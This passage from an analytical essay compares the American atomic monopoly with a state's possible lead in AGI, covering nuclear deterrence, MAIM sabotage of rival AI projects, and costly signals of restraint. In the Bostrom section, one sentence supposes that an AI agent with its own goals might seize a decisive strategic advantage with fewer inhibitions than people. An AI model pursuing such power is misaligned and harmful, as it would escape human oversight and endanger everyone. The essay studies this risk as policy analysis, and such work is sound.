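Fearon finds a perfect defense even less likely. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and a state that no longer trusted its missiles could smuggle small bombs into the leader's cities or hide them offshore. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defenses. The only capability Fearon concedes would defeat these measures is highly effective mind control, which he considers unlikely.

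Fearon concludes that AGI would not let a state conquer a nuclear power, however rich it made that state. He points to North Korea, whose economy is tiny compared with America's but whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. This weakens the leader's motive to strike as well as its chances of success. If AGI cannot undo deterrence, a rival with AGI could not disarm the leader either, so the leader has much less reason to fear a rival catching up.

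Others think AGI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, enough superiority to get its way against all rivals and to keep that position. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes how this might happen. For example, AI would give the leader new weapons of mass destruction or "fog-of-war machines" that make battlefield information untrustworthy. Beyond a certain point, the leader could maintain or widen its lead indefinitely. Aschenbrenner argues that the military advantage would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents."

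Many of Fearon's countermeasures, such as digging shelters, building decoys and placing weapons offshore, could take years, and a rival might not have that long if the leading state's technology were improving very fast. Fearon acknowledges that AGI could improve the odds that a first strike would succeed against current forces, but he expects governments to strengthen those forces in response. His argument is strongest on confidence, because the leading state would have to risk its cities on an attack it had never tested.

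The claim of decisive advantage also requires a large lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), argue that such a lead would be hard to get, and cite research on earlier general-purpose technologies suggesting that AI is unlikely to produce military dominance quickly. Stokes agrees that a state would still have to turn AGI into wealth and power, which might sometimes be unworkable. A state with a lead of a few months would have to invent, mass-produce and deploy new weapons before its rival caught up. Fearon's view is more convincing for a lead of that length, but less certain for a lead of several years during which machines did most of the research and much of the manufacturing.

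### Bostrom on the unused monopoly

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the idea of a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he discussed the atomic monopoly as a chance at world dominance that the United States did not take. In his account, the United States might have built up its arsenal and then destroyed, or threatened to destroy, any rival's atomic industry, or it might have used its bombs as a bargaining chip to create a strong world government without vetoes. He noted that Russell and von Neumann had favored the first, harsher course, and that the Baruch Plan was a version of the second.

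Bostrom used the example to ask whether a group with such an advantage would exploit it. He thought people might hold back because they did not want to gamble what they already had, could not agree among themselves, or were unsure of their own strength. An artificial agent with goals of its own might have fewer of these inhibitions.

The United States is a poor example of a state that left a decisive advantage unused, because it did not have one during its atomic monopoly. The arsenal that Bostrom's harsher course required did not exist until the early 1950s, after the monopoly had ended. Truman could have built it sooner, so it is more accurate to say that the United States declined to turn its technological lead into a decisive advantage. A state with AGI could make the same choice, but if AI designed and built the weapons, producing them might take much less deliberate effort than building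 an atomic arsenal did.

### Which lessons would still apply

If Fearon is right, most of what restrained the United States would also restrain a state with AGI. That state could do great damage but could not be sure of winning, and its rival could retaliate against its cities, much as the Soviet Union could have seized Western Europe in 1948. The state with AGI would also have better reason to wait than Truman had. Truman's advisers expected a Soviet bomb to put American cities in new danger, but Chinese missiles can already reach those cities, and AGI would not change that much.

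The danger in that case would come from leaders who did not accept Fearon's argument. Mueller argues that decision-makers' expectations of AGI matter more for deterrence than its actual capabilities. A president as confident in an AI-designed attack as Anderson was in his bombers would be dangerous, and might struggle to check the plan if few people understood the system that produced it.

If AGI does give a decisive advantage, the episode is much less reassuring. The obstacles that did most to prevent a war in the 1940s were practical, and an AGI that could disarm a nuclear rival would remove the main ones. Moral aversion and opposition from voters and allies would remain, but nobody knows whether they would stop an attack that was likely to succeed with little harm to the attacker.

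The leader would probably have AGI for some time before it had the weapons to disarm its rivals. During that time, like Truman, it would have a large technological lead but little ability to use it, and striking early would expose it to retaliation that it might later be able to prevent. Once it had the weapons, it might try an ultimatum before striking. Stalin would probably have refused one, but he had an army that could reach the English Channel. A rival that believed its nuclear forces were useless would have far less to bargain with.

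## How rivals would respond to a temporary AGI lead

The Soviet Union had no way to attack the American atomic program during the monopoly, so it raced to build its own bomb, with the help of spies. A state that fell behind in AI today could likewise race and steal. China and Russia could also sabotage American data centers from a distance, and their nuclear weapons would give Washington a strong reason to limit its response.

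Burdette and Demelash think a war to stop a rival from getting AGI is unlikely. Others expect that any serious attempt to dominate the world through AI would provoke an attack.

### The case for mutual sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Their argument is mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which might follow soon after AGI. If only one state had superintelligence, it might invent weapons fast enough to overcome nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not count on its goodwill, so they would act before it succeeded. They might begin with covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centers. If every state expected this, none would try for a monopoly.

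The proposal is called "mutual assured AI malfunction," or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that MAIM is both a forecast that rivals will sabotage a bid for dominance and a recommendation that governments make this threat clearer and more reliable to keep the peace.

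*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a Time article by Hendrycks and his coauthors, compares AI with the atomic monopoly and says that the pursuit of a nuclear monopoly eventually gave way to a stable balance. But nobody sabotaged the American program, so the 1940s are a precedent for rivals racing to catch up and stealing secrets, not for sabotage. The balance was also unstable at first, as NSC-68 warned in 1950.

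In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that other states could consider a bid for dominance through superintelligence an act of war, which would make sabotaging it self-defense. General Anderson redefined an act of war in much the same way in 1947, but he did not explain why Moscow could not do the same. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, expect every major power to claim this right against every other.

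### The RAND objections

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticized MAIM soon after it appeared, and Mazarr restates their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. One objection is that the threat isn't credible because there are too many targets to destroy without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a rival need only disrupt the most advanced projects. These depend on data centers too large and hot to hide easily underground, on companies with remarkably lax security, and on chip supplies that a powerful state could block for months or years.

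That answer works only while the projects stay vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protecting their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr, by contrast, wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure so that nobody is tempted to attack it.

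The RAND critics also doubt that a government could know when to strike. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe reliably than the proposal assumes. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could lead to mistaken attacks, but they argue that the race to superintelligence would create this danger with or without MAIM. This is a fair defense of the forecast but a weaker one of the recommendation, because a government that has publicly promised to act on certain signs will find it harder to ignore ambiguous ones.

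Hendrycks and Khoja propose a threshold of fully autonomous AI research, in which large numbers of AI systems design their successors. *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis's paper for MIRI, finds that the proposal does not yet meet the usual conditions for deterrence. Abecassis also objected that such research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections say it would take months to years. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken the grid down.

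AI takes over research gradually, however, which is harder to notice than a blackout. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with no single moment when a rival would have to act or accept defeat.

Another objection is that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to abandon its project. A state that gives up has no superintelligence, and one whose project is sabotaged is in much the same position, but carrying on at least offers a chance of success. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would still be useful, because the state would have to spend money and time on protection, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. But then sabotage would delay the project without necessarily deterring it, and the rival would still have to decide whether to bomb it.

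Mazarr's most important criticism is that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. The threat of mutual destruction kept the peace because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both to stay ready to strike first. He and his RAND colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Hendrycks and Khoja concede the difference but call the comparison unhelpful, since MAIM depends on disrupting a project rather than retaliating for an attack. It is plausible that states will sabotage each other's AI projects, at least covertly, but much less plausible that this would produce a stable balance.

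### Whether a race would invite attack

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) also expect a bid for superintelligence to invite attack, but they conclude that states should agree not to race. They start from two assumptions that Americans who favor a race usually make: superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this. If both are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival.

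A full nuclear attack on the United States would be suicidal, so Katzke and Futerman expect a limited attack using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or possibly tactical nuclear weapons. The attacker would hope that Washington also wanted to avoid a nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman call such an attack preemptive, though it would be preventive in the sense used for the 1940s.

They find only three conditions under which the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and none is attractive:

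- **Its rivals do not understand what superintelligence could do.** In that case they are not racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
- **It keeps its progress secret.** Rivals could probably detect a project of this size from its energy use, buildings, supply chains and staff.
- **Its rivals think they can win.** The race would then be so close that nobody could afford to slow down for safety.

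Something like the last condition held in the 1940s, when Stalin believed that his scientists could build a bomb.

Espionage makes the problem worse for the leader, because rivals that can steal its models can erase its lead, and rivals that can't have more reason to attack. On this argument, better security might lengthen a lead in AI while making it more dangerous to hold. Katzke and Futerman cite the leaks from the Manhattan Project as evidence that perfect security is impossible.

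The evidence that a rival would attack is weak. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. But the players were not risking their own cities, so they may have been much more willing to attack than a government would be.

### Why states might still hold back

Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and cooperating as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their example, both states get 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the rival holds back with probability q, holding back is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so a state should hold back if q is above 1/9.

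The result depends heavily on the value of racing alone. Katzke and Futerman set it low because a lone racer might provoke a war, lose control of its AI or destroy its own democracy. If racing alone were worth 9, a state should hold back only if it thought its rival more likely than not to do the same. If it were worth more than 10, the state should race whatever its rival did. Katzke and Futerman want inspections to make each side more confident that the other is holding back, but governments that disagree about the dangers would also disagree about whether inspections were enough.

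Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful that a rival would attack. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. It is also unclear whether cyberattacks would stop an AI program. Bombing data centers would mean attacking a country with nuclear weapons over an activity that looks harmless. They find it hard to imagine either China or the United States going to war for that.

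They make an exception for a rival whose AI was clearly improving itself very fast. The United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and a state might take a similar risk to avoid permanent inferiority. The comparison is imperfect because an AI's self-improvement could not be photographed from the air, as the missiles were, and because a state behind in AI might lack the large advantage in nuclear weapons that the United States had over the Soviet Union.

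Rendall and colleagues also question whether there is a race to superintelligence. China's public statements and behavior do not clearly suggest that it is trying to build it first, though it might start trying if Americans insist that it already is. A race could also raise the risk of war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. War may be more likely to start there than with an attack on American data centers, because Taiwan's status is already in dispute.

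### Reassuring a rival

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask instead how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could do so easily. Hendrycks and Khoja think such promises are useless, and write that Russia "would not take solace in American assurances." Patell and Guest agree that complete reassurance would probably be impossible if a rival were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it. But they do not think a rival would be that sure.

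Suppose a rival puts three chances at 60 percent each: that AI can give one state a decisive advantage, that the United States will get it, and that it will then use it to destroy the rival's independence. The chance that the rival loses its independence is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent. If that loss would do the rival 100 units of harm and a preventive war would do 20, the rival should attack when the chance is above 20 percent, assuming an attack would work. Persuading the rival to lower only its last estimate to 50 percent would reduce the chance to 18 percent, which is enough to prevent the attack.

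Promises alone may not change the rival's estimate, because an aggressive government would make them too. Patell and Guest therefore consider costly signals, which are more convincing because the state gives something up to send them or would lose something by breaking its word.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that it would be embarrassing to break |
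| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilizing troops |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | Depositing assets with a third party |

Sunk and installment costs are poor evidence that a state will keep a promise not to dominate its rivals. Suppose domination would be worth 100 to an aggressive state. After spending 30 to look peaceful, it ends up with 70 if it dominates them and −30 if it doesn't, so domination is still worth 100 more. An aggressive state would gladly spend the 30 to avoid being attacked before it was ready. A penalty for breaking the promise can change its behavior, but only if it is at least as large as the gain from domination.

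A promise made before a large gain in power may not bind the state afterwards, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. AI might make a country so rich that a fine which seems enormous today would be trivial. Other countries might no longer be able to punish it, and its own voters might not want to. The other obstacle they identify, the type shift problem, is that a government's aims can change. New leaders take office, and existing leaders may want more once they can get it.

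The surest way around both problems would be a guarantee that the United States could not dominate its rivals. It might build AI systems that could not design certain weapons, or that refused to help attack other countries. Patell and Guest call these foreclosure guarantees and admit that nobody knows how to provide them. Developers can't yet make AI refuse reliably. Rivals would need to check the known systems and be sure there were no secret ones. Even a harmless system might help build a more dangerous successor, or make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons.

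Patell and Guest also suggest steps the United States could take sooner, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave, or giving Congress more control over first strikes. The wording of such a law would matter. A 2014 war powers bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, which might exclude a quick attack by machines. A more ambitious idea is to keep many American AI chips in a country that could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

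### Why Moscow was not reassured

Patell and Guest's argument helps explain why four years without an American attack did so little to reassure Stalin, although they do not discuss the atomic monopoly. While the United States had too few bombs to win a war, a government that planned to attack once it had enough would have behaved much like one that never meant to attack, so Moscow could learn little from not being attacked.

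The power shift problem was also severe. If Truman had promised in 1946 never to attack, he would have done so when the United States had nine bombs. By 1952 it had at least 800. The Baruch Plan came closest to a foreclosure guarantee, but it would have removed the bombs only in its final stage and would not have removed the knowledge of how to build them.

American aims could change too. Truman publicly rejected preventive war in 1950, but Eisenhower raised the possibility again in his 1953 memorandum to Dulles. Soviet leaders could know that one president could not bind the next, even without seeing that memorandum.

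Some American actions might have counted as restraint. The United States demobilized most of its army, but it would have done so whatever it planned for the bomb, because Americans wanted their soldiers home. Civilian custody of the bombs restrained military officers but not the president. The government kept its most reassuring policy, the commitment in NSC 20/4 to "methods short of war," secret, while Moscow could read General Kenney's public remarks about a plan to destroy Soviet cities.

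Better signals might still have failed to slow the Soviet bomb program. Stalin worried less about an early attack than about American pressure, and a promise to respect Soviet survival would have left Washington free to apply that pressure. The kind of restraint Patell and Guest propose could likewise persuade a rival not to bomb American data centers while it kept racing to build AGI.

A short lead makes reassurance easier in one respect. As Patell and Guest point out, a rival may need to trust the leader only until it catches up. Stalin would have had to trust the United States for four years, all of them under Truman, but neither government knew in 1945 how long the monopoly would last.
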